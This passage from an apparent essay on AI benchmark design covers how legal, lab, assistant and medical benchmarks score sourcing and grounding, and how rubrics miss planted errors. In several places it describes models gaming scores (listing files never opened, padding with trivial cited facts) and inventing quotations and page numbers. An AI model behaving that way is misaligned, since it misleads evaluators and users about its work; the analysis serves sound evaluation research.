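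The answer score is a weighted sum with penalties, the same formula HealthBench uses. It is meant to show how much of a lawyer-quality work product the model has completed. The source score covers only the points that a reader would need a document to verify. For example, if the rubric requires the answer to state that a termination fee is $10,000,000, the answer earns a source point for linking that statement to a document that proves it. An answer can therefore have a high answer score and a low source score.

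Harvey is less clear about what the source points are divided by. Its description starts from the points the rubric requires, but its summary defines the score as the share of correct statements that have an accurate source. Suppose a rubric requires ten such points, and an answer makes four of them, each with a good source. Its source score is 40% on the first reading and 100% on the second. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024), a follow-up post from September, supports the second reading, since it counts the valid points the model makes. A very short answer could then get a perfect source score, so the source score means little without the answer score.

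The follow-up post also sets a low standard for what counts as a source. A link to the right document is enough, even if the document is a long merger agreement and the lawyer still has to find the clause. Harvey requires its own products to link to the specific passage. Unnecessary sources neither earn nor lose points.

In the first results, Harvey's models had an answer score of 74%. The public models of the time got users "more than halfway" to a finished work product, in Harvey's words. The gap in source scores was much wider. Apart from Harvey's product, only ChatGPT gave sources on a meaningful number of tasks without being asked.

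When Harvey asked the other models for sources, they invented quotations and page numbers, and their answers got much worse. In one example, ChatGPT's answer became shorter and gave a wrong termination fee. Harvey decided that asking for sources would unfairly lower the answer scores, so it scored the models without asking for them.

The source scores therefore measured whether models cited sources by default more than whether they could, and Harvey had designed its own product to cite them. A lawyer who used the products as sold would have noticed the same difference. But the scores are weak evidence of what the other models could have done, and no evidence about the models of 2026.

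Harvey's later benchmark, LAB, treats citations differently, covering them in pass-or-fail criteria along with facts, deadlines and dollar amounts. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria. An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion, and one task about a company takeover has 57. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule much as Maloo defends KWBench's, arguing that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful.

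Where the rubric requires a citation, leaving it out now affects the score in the same way as missing a risk. The announcement describes no separate source score, so a lawyer would have to read the individual verdicts to see whether an answer left out a citation or missed a risk.

### Conclusion and verification in TwinLab-Bench

A source score shows whether a reader could check a claim, but not whether the model relied on the source. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to testing that reliance by scoring whether an AI agent reached its answer from evidence it gathered during the run.

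TwinLab-Bench has 52 tasks taken from the records of real laboratories. An agent receives the notebooks and data that a laboratory had at one point in its work, requests experiments within a budget, and submits a report. A second agent stands in for the laboratory and either looks up the recorded result of each experiment or calculates one with programs built for that laboratory. A judge then compares the report with what the laboratory later found.

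In one task, a protein reading came from soap in the buffer solution, not from the cells. The rubrics often split such a finding into two items. A conclusion item would check that the report names the soap as the cause. A verification item would check that the agent had evidence from its own experiments, such as a measurement of the buffer without cells. The judge can check for this evidence because it has the experiment log. For every item, it must cite either the report or the number of an experimental request.

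Each task also has a few core items, and a report that misses full credit on any of them scores zero, as with KWBench's mandatory criteria. If the judge gives a core item full credit, two more calls check the verdict independently, and the item scores zero if either check fails.

These double checks can correct only wrong passes, since nobody rechecks a core item that the judge has marked down. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unmet item 20% of the time and wrongly fails a met one 5% of the time, and that its errors are independent. If an item must pass three calls, the chance of a wrong pass falls from 20% to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the chance of a wrong failure rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. In practice the calls probably share many errors, so both effects will be smaller.

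This is a sensible trade if wrong passes are the more common error, and there is some evidence that it doesn't make the results erratic. Wan and Zhu had the judge grade 36 runs three times each, and in 34 of them it was consistent about whether the score was zero. In the other two, the verdict depended on a core item with a borderline condition.

The tasks are hard for current models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2, while the other models and settings scored between 5.4 and 31.7. The expert solutions from the laboratories' records averaged 97.8 under the same rules. Of the 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments, seven failed because it accepted an explanation without testing it. In one of those seven, a sugar measurement on oyster tissue was about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out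 as the cause, but it never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount.

### Correct reports that score zero

The rule also rejects some correct reports. Wan and Zhu had a model sort 126 reports by whether they agreed with the laboratory's later findings, without showing it the scores. It classified 43 as correct, and a report could count as correct even if its verification was too weak to pass. Their sampling method implies that only 37 of the 126 reports passed, so at least six of the 43 scored zero.

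Giving credit for evidence suits a laboratory deciding what to do next, because it would otherwise have to repeat the experiments to tell a lucky guess from a tested result. Someone who only wants to know how often the agent is right would need just the conclusion items.

Wan and Zhu also ran 33 tasks with a budget of zero. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them, although DeepSeek-flash passed six with its normal budget. Wan and Zhu take this as evidence that prior knowledge isn't enough to pass. But an agent that cannot run experiments will fail any core item that requires new evidence, however good its guess, so the result is partly a consequence of the scoring rules.

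Two other tests are more convincing. Without tools or data, Opus 5.5 did not recall the published conclusion of any task and worked out the answer to only two. Wan and Zhu also changed the true state of some laboratories without changing the agent's starting files. In 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new state, whereas an agent answering from memory would have given the old answer.

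### Naming the right files in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks for AI assistants, 90 of them graded by rubric. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. In 77 of the tasks, the user asks which files the assistant used, and at least one criterion checks that the answer names them.

In one task, the assistant must choose a restaurant for four people from a folder of 180 files. It has to consider two allergies, the group's usual spending and when the host must be back at work. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 met every criterion except the one about sources. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

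The criterion requires the assistant to list five sources: the group chat, the host's calendar, a list of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. This is stricter than the request, which was to name "the exact files you used" for the decision on budget and timing. The chat already includes the times when the host leaves work and must be back online. An assistant could reasonably work out the timing from the chat, truthfully leave the calendar off its list, and fail the criterion.

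The judge grades the finished note, so the criterion tests whether the note lists the expected files, not whether the assistant used them. An assistant that listed the calendar without opening it would meet the criterion. Koc and colleagues point out that the counts cannot show which files an agent read.

Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the judge. When people regraded a sample of ShellBench verdicts of all kinds, they overturned 16 of 80 failures but only 12 of 198 passes. Even so, the user did ask for the files, and an answer is harder to check without all of them. The 26% is a fair measure of how often assistants produced the note the rubric's author wanted, but a poor measure of how often they would have sent the group to the right restaurant.

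### A cap on one criterion

Missing sources have a much smaller effect in *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026), a system that reads scientific papers and proposes research problems. Five judge models score each proposal from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, one of which is "source-grounded specificity". If a proposal gives no source or context, the judges may award at most 4 on that criterion. This cap doesn't affect the other nine criteria, whereas KWBench-style gates and caps apply to the whole score.

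Proposals from AI-Scientist-v2, a rival system running on Claude Opus, averaged 2.97 for grounding, against 7.43 for SGHA's. The two systems' overall scores were nearly equal, at 5.84 and 5.99. The judge gives the overall score as a general impression rather than averaging the criteria, so a low grounding score doesn't automatically lower it.

The cap depends on whether a field in the proposal is filled in. SGHA produces a list of supporting papers by design. AI-Scientist-v2 also searches the literature, but if its output doesn't contain the sources, the judges see "not provided". The judges may not use outside knowledge, so a proposal with invented sources could escape the cap.

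The table compares these rules and applies them to answer C in the loan question, which cites files that the model never opened.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | If the evidence is missing | Effect on answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigLaw Bench (Harvey) | A document proves the statement | The source score falls | None, if the cited files contain the right figures |
| TwinLab-Bench (Wan and Zhu) | The agent obtained supporting evidence in the run | The item loses credit, and the report scores zero if the item is core | Loses credit or scores zero |
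| ShellBench (Koc and colleagues) | The answer names the expected files | The answer fails | None, if it names the right files |
| SGHA (Gharat and Komiyama) | The proposal describes its sources | One criterion gets at most 4 out of 10 | None |

Only TwinLab-Bench's rule would reliably catch C, because only its judge looks at what the agent did. A plausible list of files would satisfy the other three rules.

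### A multiplier for the loan question

A tester who has the tool log could also build grounding into the score by multiplication. As an invented rule, let *g* be the share of an answer's source-dependent claims that are tied to files the model opened. Then

$$\text{final score} = \text{score after deductions}\times(0.5+0.5\,g)$$

An answer whose claims all come from opened files keeps its full score, and an answer with no such claims keeps half.

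| | Score after deductions | *g* | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.67 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Answer B | 0.58 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Answer C | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The multiplier breaks the tie between A and C, which seems right because a lender could trace A's figures to the accounts. It also puts C well below B, although C's conclusion is correct and B's is wrong. C would score higher than B only if more than three quarters of its claims were tied to opened files. This order depends on the 0.5 in the formula, and nothing in the example justifies choosing 0.5 over, say, 0.8.

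A single number also doesn't show why an answer scored badly. A fourth answer, from a model that opened every file but earned only 4 of the 12 points, would also score 0.33. Its developer would have to improve the model's analysis, while C's developer would have to make the model open the files. With separate scores for content and grounding, C would get 0.67 and 0, and the fourth answer would get 0.33 and 1. The lender might reject both answers, but could ask C's model to try again with the files.

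Multiplication also gives the wrong result when penalties push a score below zero. An answer that earned no points and triggered the −4 penalty would score −0.33. If the answer had no grounding, the multiplier would raise its score to −0.17, so it would gain from its lack of evidence. Clipping negative scores to zero before multiplying avoids this, but useless and harmful answers then score the same again.

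### Grounded errors and correct answers from memory

A claim can be tied to a source and still be false. Answer B misread the due date in a file the model had opened, and the multiplier leaves its score unchanged because *g* records only the connection to the file. Sources can be wrong too. In ShellBench's restaurant task, a saved web page lists one restaurant as open until 22:00, but a later email says it is closed for a private event. An answer that recommended this restaurant and cited the page would be well grounded but useless. BigLaw Bench avoids part of this problem because it gives source points only for correct statements.

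Taking credit away from a correct answer because it lacks evidence can be unfair if the model answered from memory. In the loan question, it seems fair, because no model could know a private company's cash balance without reading the accounts. If C's figures are right, it got them from somewhere the lender cannot inspect. It also seems fair in TwinLab-Bench, where almost none of the answers came from memory. But a model that is asked whether antibiotics work against a cold can answer correctly without opening anything, and halving its score would penalize it for skipping an unnecessary search. A tester can reduce this problem by counting a claim as source-dependent only if a competent professional would have had to look it up.

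Models can also raise their scores by citing trivial facts. Suppose C contains four source-dependent claims, none tied to an opened file. If the model opens one file and adds six trivial facts from it, such as the company's address, *g* rises from 0 to 0.6 and the score from 0.33 to 0.53, though the four original claims are no better supported. Counting only the claims that the rubric requires would prevent this. ShellBench's criterion has a similar weakness. When it is unclear which files the rubric requires, an assistant scores best by naming every plausible one, unless another criterion penalizes long lists.

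This would matter less if grounded answers were usually more accurate, since a tester could then use grounding as a rough substitute for correctness.

### Google's AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench and received overviews for 3,481. They compared each overview's sources with the top five ordinary results and measured how well the cited pages supported its statements. They also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews using HealthBench's physician-written rubrics.

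The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results. Their sources scored slightly lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page names a qualified author.

A small classifier trained for this task checked 12,175 cited statements against the cited pages and found support for 47.1%. It was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7% (confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. About a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

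On the physicians' rubrics, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). The table shows how the combined score for accuracy and completeness related to the sources. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that overviews with better sources or grounding always scored higher, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Property of the overview | Rank correlation with accuracy and completeness |
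|---|---|
| Share of checked statements supported by a cited page | 0.01 |
| Source quality by the JAMA criteria (authorship, references, dates, disclosure) | −0.05 |
| Source quality by the HONcode criteria (authority, respect for the doctor's role) | 0.10 |

By the physicians' criteria, overviews that cited nothing scored about the same as those with citations, at 40.4% and 39.2%, but the multiplier would halve the uncited group's average to 20.2%. It would also apply most often to high-risk questions, because overviews cited nothing for 17.6% of these, compared with 6.4% of low-risk questions. Yet overviews scored highest on the high-risk questions.

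Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write its answers largely from what it learned in training, or may write first and look for matching citations afterwards. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it shows which pages an overview cited but not which ones the model used. Comparing the same model with and without search would help.

The lack of a relation is also less surprising given that grounding concerns what an overview says, while 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for things they left out. The measure of grounding is also coarse. There were fewer than four checked statements per overview with citations, and the classifier agreed with human readers on only 81% of a sample. This noise could easily hide a weak relation. On short questions, where a single search is more typical, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06.

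The study is therefore good evidence that grounding can't be used as a measure of accuracy, at least for this product and these questions. Citations are still useful, because a reader who wants to check the advice about the child's head needs a page that contains it. Both points favour scoring grounding and accuracy separately over using a multiplier.

The physicians' rubrics also revealed errors that a more general check had missed. For 2,065 of the overviews, the rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. Even among overviews that met the general criterion of having no factually incorrect information, 28% made one.

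## Planted medical errors that rubrics miss

The physicians' rubrics exposed specific errors in Google's overviews because a physician had predicted them. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) tested errors that the rubric's author may not have predicted. They planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and had a judge model score both versions by the same rubric. On HealthBench, the two versions got the same score 58% of the time.

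### Correct and false answers under three rubrics

Farrow and colleagues began with a smaller test on ready-made pairs of answers, drawn from 1,000 questions in the medical benchmark MedHallu. Each question has a correct answer, taken from a research abstract, and a plausible false one written by a language model. MedHallu's developers rated each false answer as easy, medium or hard to detect, based on how many of three strong models it fooled. In about half the pairs, the correct answer refers to its own study ("our findings") and the false one usually doesn't, which gives the correct answer an unfair advantage. Farrow and colleagues dropped these pairs, which left 490.

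Three judge models scored the answers with three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric has the same 12 criteria for every question, including three about factual accuracy. OpenRubrics, a rubric-writing model, produces about eight criteria per question but words them as general principles. The RubricHub system produces about 29 per question, and most name a specific fact.

To compare the rubrics, Farrow and colleagues used a measure called paired AUROC. Let *S*(*a*⁺) be the score of the correct answer in a pair and *S*(*a*⁻) the score of the false one. Over *N* pairs,

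$$\text{paired AUROC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+)>S(a_i^-)\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+)=S(a_i^-)\right]\right)$$

This is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, plus half the share of ties. It is 1 if the correct answer always scores higher and 0.5 if the winner is random. A rubric that tied every pair would also get 0.5, so the figure is more informative when reported with the tie rate.

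| Rubric | Qwen3-14B, hard pairs | Llama3-70B, hard pairs | GPT-4.1, hard pairs | GPT-4.1, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 | 0.826 |

On hard pairs, RubricHub's specific criteria helped every judge and made the choice of judge matter much less. With the generic rubric, the smallest judge preferred the false answer more often than the correct one. The specific criteria name facts that a judge only has to find in the text, whereas deciding whether an answer is "medically accurate" requires medical knowledge.

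The advantage of specific criteria is less clear with a knowledgeable judge. Over all pairs, GPT-4.1 did almost as well with the generic rubric as with RubricHub's, and much better than with OpenRubrics. Tailoring criteria to a question apparently helps little unless the criteria name facts.

RubricHub also had access to the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from, and rubric authors rarely have a source that fits the question so closely. On the hard pairs, a small model that only checked whether this text supported each answer did nearly as well as the rubrics.

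### Removing the fact-checking criteria

Farrow and colleagues had a model sort the 5,633 RubricHub criteria for the hard questions. It classed 79% as fact-checking, meaning a reference book would settle whether an answer meets them. The others concern things like tone, structure and coverage. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the 195 hard pairs with and without the fact-checking criteria.

| Criteria used | Correct answer higher | Tie | False answer higher | Paired AUROC |
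|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 0.792 |
| Without fact-checking | 46.7% | 39.0% | 14.4% | 0.662 |

Most of the lost wins became ties. A false answer can be just as clear, confident and well organized as a correct one, so the two often get the same verdicts on everything except the facts. Among criteria that at least one answer in a pair met, those that checked facts were about twice as likely as the others to separate the two answers.

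Part of the increase in ties may simply come from having fewer criteria. Removing the fact-checking criteria left only about six per question, and scores built from six verdicts tie more often than scores built from 29. Removing the same number of criteria at random would show how much of the increase this explains.

### Planting one error at a time

The main experiment used 500 questions from HealthBench, 514 from HealthBench Professional, and 521 from LiveMedBench, which collects real cases from online medical consultations. OpenAI's o3 answered each question. Two other models independently decided which of 13 types of error would fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. If both models agreed that a type fit, another model made one small edit to introduce that error, without using the rubric.

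A program checked the size of each edit. A dosage error could replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words), and an invented study could add at most about two sentences. Another model checked that the error was present, that it could plausibly affect the patient's care and that the text still read well. This produced 6,344 pairs of original and altered answers. One edit put aspirin into advice on a child's ear infection that had originally read "pain/fever medicine (like acetaminophen or ibuprofen)". Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children.

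Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This is a low threshold, since such a change only had to be possible. The reviewers also saw the edit highlighted.

The reviewers agreed with each other on 81 of the 117 pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needless urgency. One edit cited an invented registry of 15,000 cases for a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to agree to surgery. In such a case, scoring the two versions equally is not clearly a failure. But every reviewer who saw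 a wrong dose or a wrong threshold said it could change the patient's care.

### Which errors changed the score

| Benchmark | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in the HealthBench sample, which probably explains many of its ties.

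Even the 31.1% for HealthBench overstates how often the judge noticed the error. The judge scored the altered answer higher in 11.2% of cases, although its only difference from the original was a mistake. Much of this is probably noise, because 13% of the pairs changed category when the same judge regraded all the HealthBench answers on another day. If noise is equally likely to favour either version, it also accounts for about 11 points of the 31.1%, so the error itself lowered the score in only about a fifth of cases.

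The next table gives the paired AUROC for each type of error. It also shows how many reviews said the error could change the patient's care, and how many altered HealthBench answers had no question-specific criterion about the content the edit changed.

| Planted error | Could change care | No relevant criterion | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 0.846 | 0.680 | 0.531 |
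| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.761 | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| Urges emergency care needlessly | 72% | 47% | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.512 |
| Omits a critical step | 94% | 35% | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.535 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.534 |
| Applies a finding too broadly | 67% | 64% | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
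| Unwarranted confidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Wrong threshold or target | 100% | 88% | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.506 |

The thirteenth type, failing to ask for necessary information, occurred in only six HealthBench pairs. On HealthBench, the original won a majority of pairs for only the first three types in the table. For wrong doses and thresholds, the original's win rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance on all three benchmarks, even though the reviewers were unanimous about these errors.

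The choice of judge made some difference. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 0.608, GLM 5.2 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.656, but a tie was the most common result for all three. Errors also had less effect on the scores of longer answers, perhaps because a long answer often gives the right advice elsewhere.

### Why a false sentence can cost nothing

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that chest pain is urgent and will probably include a criterion about calling for help, but no author can list every number an answer might get wrong or every study a model might invent. Two thirds of the altered answers had no question-specific criterion about the changed content. Criteria about other content didn't distinguish the altered answers from the originals better than chance.

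The same thing happens to answer A in the loan question. Suppose the model adds the sentence "The loan is secured on the company's warehouse", when the loan is unsecured. A lender who believed this might decide to wait for the money. The answer still reaches the right conclusion and states the sum due and the cash held. It leaves out the loan condition and the main uncertainty, and it doesn't mention the cancelled credit line. All five verdicts stay the same, so the score is still 8/12, or 0.67. If the false sentence had been the one error the rubric lists, the score would have fallen to 4/12, or 0.33.

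A gate on the conclusion wouldn't help, because the conclusion is correct. The grounding multiplier, *g*, would fall if the model made the false sentence up, but not if it misread a file it had opened, because the sentence would still count as grounded. With three grounded claims and the made-up one, *g* would be 0.75 and the score about 0.58. But if the tester counts only claims that the rubric requires, the false sentence wouldn't affect *g* in either case.

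The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program change can violate a requirement missing from the rubric even when the judge grades every written criterion correctly. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of two attempts at a spreadsheet task that both put the correct totals in a new column. One uses formulas, while the other uses pasted numbers that won't update. They get the same score because no criterion checks for this difference. The RubricCraft system compares several attempts at a task and repairs the rubric to cover differences it missed. This should work well for errors that appear in at least one of the attempts, but the next model may make a new error.

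Writing more criteria is not enough to catch these errors. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but when the extra verdicts broke a tie, they favoured the altered answer about as often as the original, so the paired AUROC hardly changed.

A relevant criterion can also miss the error. For dosage errors, Farrow and colleagues counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug. An answer can meet a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol for the pain" with any dose, including a dangerous one. The criterion would have to state the right dose to catch the error.

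### Criteria for known types of error

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a penalty criterion for each of the 13 error types, each worth −7, the average penalty in their HealthBench sample. These criteria can be written without knowing the particular question, and with them the judge detected some error types far more often.

The second was to check the answer's claims against the web. GPT-4.1 split an answer into about 32 claims, turned each into a Google search and decided whether the results supported it. Farrow and colleagues applied this check to 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. They left out omissions because a missing step leaves no claim to check. The table shows how often each method flagged the error and how often the web check flagged the original text in the same place.

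| Planted error | Penalty for this type, altered answers | Web check, altered answers | Web check, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 91% | 100% | 54% |
| Urges emergency care needlessly | 86% | 56% | 53% |
| Wrong treatment | 62% | 97% | 61% |
| Advises waiting when care is urgent | 44% | 69% | 62% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 31% | 83% | 56% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27% | 80% | 40% |
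| Wrong threshold or target | 17% | 61% | 53% |

The penalties worked least well on some of the errors that matter most. Instructing a judge to look for a wrong threshold doesn't give it the correct one. When answers were altered to omit something, the judge applied the penalty to only 2% of them.

Most of the penalties rarely applied to original answers, but the one for failing to ask for information applied to about 45% of them. It would take seven points from nearly half of all answers, with or without a planted error. The judge also confused error types. When an answer contained a wrong treatment, the judge applied at least one penalty for another type 72.5% of the time, so an answer could lose 14 points or more for a single mistake.

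The 91% for invented evidence is misleading. Farrow and colleagues took 30 of these answers and replaced the invented study with a real one published after 2024. The judge labeled the evidence fabricated in 29 of them, in some cases because it treated 2026 as the future. It made the same error in 8 of 10 answers with real studies from before 2024. The judge apparently flagged almost any specific study, so this penalty would mainly discourage models from citing research. Comparing citations with the tool log, as EvidenceAgentBench does, avoids the problem.

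### Checking claims against the web

The web check did better on doses and diagnoses, where the judge needs a fact that the rubric doesn't contain. Overall, it flagged the planted error in 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged the original text in 55%. Some of the flags on the original text may be correct, because nobody had verified that o3's answers had no errors. Until someone does, the 22-point difference is a better guide to the check's value than the 78%. For needless urgency, the difference was only 3 points.

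Better sources might reduce the false alarms. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, which checks answers against a collection of medical texts, but it split each answer into about 170 claims and would have exceeded their budget. A web search would be useless for the loan question because the accounts are private, so the checker would have to compare each claim with the files in the folder. That comparison should make the false sentence about the warehouse easy to find.

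### Negated, shortened and padded answers

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers more heavily by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random or adding irrelevant ones. They then measured how the scores changed on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions.

Reversing sentences lowered scores strongly, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. The apparent conflict with the Oxford result may come from the different amounts of damage to the answers. If the slope is the change in score, on a scale of 0 to 1, as the share of reversed sentences goes from 0 to 1, then reversing one sentence in twenty would lower a HealthBench score by only about 0.02 on average. The average could be that small even if most single errors had no effect. A test that reverses many sentences shows that a benchmark can detect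 a thoroughly bad answer, which is much easier than detecting one dangerous line in a good answer.

How much shortening an answer changes its score depends on whether a criterion asks for the missing part. When Farrow and colleagues removed one critical step from HealthBench answers, the original scored higher than the shortened version in only 34% of pairs, even though the rubrics had a relevant criterion for this error more often than for most others.

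In *RubricRobustness*, padding lowered scores much less than reversal did. Often, more than 35% of sentences had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter. Irrelevant text does less harm than false text, but a patient has to read through it to find the advice. A rubric that ignores it also doesn't reward brevity.

### When unlisted content may be a good idea

Deducting points for anything the rubric doesn't mention could penalize valid points as well as errors. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests AI agents on finding flaws in 58 design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and on suggesting revisions. Its 1,726 criteria come from what expert reviewers said about the proposals at the time. A point that matches no criterion may be wrong, or it may be something the experts overlooked, so the benchmark neither credits nor penalizes it. Search-engine researchers use the same approach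 when nobody has assessed every document.

This affects a large part of what the agents write. GPT-6 Astra, at its second-highest effort setting, made about 22 suggestions per task and met about nine criteria. At least 13 of the suggestions therefore earned no points of their own, and the score doesn't show whether they were insights or mistakes.

To discourage guessing, SLR-Eval scores each criterion 1 if the agent's suggestions satisfy it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Grok 4.6, at high effort, contradicted about two criteria per task, which lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447.

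The three-way verdict makes a fixed list somewhat more useful, because each criterion that states a correct fact also penalizes an answer that contradicts it. In the loan question, answer B would lose five points for its wrong conclusion instead of earning none, and its score would fall from 0.58 to 2/12, or 0.17. A medical criterion that states the right blood-pressure target would penalize a wrong one in the same way. But the false sentence about the warehouse contradicts nothing in the loan rubric, so answer A would keep its 0.67. Its score would also stay the same if it added a true and useful sentence, such as one saying that the company could raise cash by selling a subsidiary.

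Leaving both sentences unjudged is reasonable in a design review, where an experienced engineer reads each suggestion and can dismiss the bad ones. It is much riskier in medical advice, because a patient usually can't tell an unusual but correct dose from a wrong one. A medical tester could still leave unlisted claims out of the score, but ask clinicians to check a sample from each model, then publish the error rate separately.

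## The RIFT audit of criteria and weights

The planted errors exposed gaps in rubrics only after a judge had graded altered answers. A developer can also check a rubric for faults before using it. This is especially worthwhile when a language model wrote the rubric because, according to Chen and colleagues, a poor enough rubric does more harm than having none.

The RubrIc-Failure Taxonomy (RIFT) is a list of nine such faults, published in 2026 in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Its developers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, derived it from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics and revised it over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of failure in further rubrics. The examples in the table are invented for the loan question.

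| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A term such as "clear" has no explanation of what counts | "Explains the company's position well" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has no reference for it | "States the correct sum due", with no sum given |
| Non-atomic (bundled) | One criterion contains several requirements, with no rule for partial credit | "States the sum due, the cash held and the loan condition" |
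| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the request requires | Nothing on whether the company can repay |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the request | "Shows the figures in a two-column table" |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "States the sum due" and "Gives the amount owed in June" |
| Hackable (gameable) | An answer can earn the points by inflating a surface feature | "Names at least ten risks" |
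| Misaligned | The criterion rewards something nobody asked for, or assumes something false | "Recommends another lender" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Lesser requirements make up for failing the main one | +1 for the conclusion, +5 for headings |

Subjective, ungrounded and bundled criteria mainly harm reproducibility, because each grader has to decide what the rubric leaves unspecified. The other six failures harm validity.

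### Missing, bundled, rigid and gameable criteria

To find missing criteria, an auditor lists what the request requires and looks for a criterion that covers each item. In one RIFT example, a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line. The rubric gives points only for a professional tone and correct language, so an email can get full marks at any length and without a subject line. This check starts from the request, so it wouldn't reveal an error that nobody foresaw, such as the false sentence about the warehouse.

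One criterion in the original loan rubric is bundled, because it gives 3 points, a quarter of the total, for stating both the sum due and the cash held. If an answer states only the sum due, a strict judge will award nothing and a lenient one may award all 3. Splitting the criterion in two would remove this ambiguity. The criterion is also ungrounded, because it doesn't include the two figures.

RIFT considers a criterion too rigid if an answer could do everything the user asked and still fail it. For example, a rubric for a small Python program is too rigid if it requires one library when others work as well. ShellBench's list of five required files arguably has the same fault. A strict criterion is fine when the user's request calls for it, for instance when a program needs data with exact field names.

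A gameable criterion rewards padding. One RIFT example gives five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages, without checking whether any are relevant. The loan criterion "names the main uncertainty" is gameable to a lesser degree, because an answer could list twenty uncertainties and leave the judge to find the main one. Requiring the answer to say which uncertainty matters most would fix this.

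### The test with 720 damaged rubrics

RIFT tested whether measurements can tell these failures apart. It took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional documents and half for command-line programming tasks, and deliberately damaged them to make 720 rubrics with one kind of failure each. To make a criterion gameable, for example, a language model replaced the real requirement with a keyword or a minimum length. The damaged rubrics cover eight of the nine kinds of failure, and RIFT tested the ninth, wrong weights, separately.

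GPT-5.5 then helped to measure 17 signals for each original and damaged rubric. One of the most useful came from a simulated panel. For each task, the model made up five experts, such as a paramedic and a cardiologist for a review of ambulance records, and had each one vote on whether a criterion was essential. If *n* of *N* experts vote yes, the content validity ratio of the criterion is

$$\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

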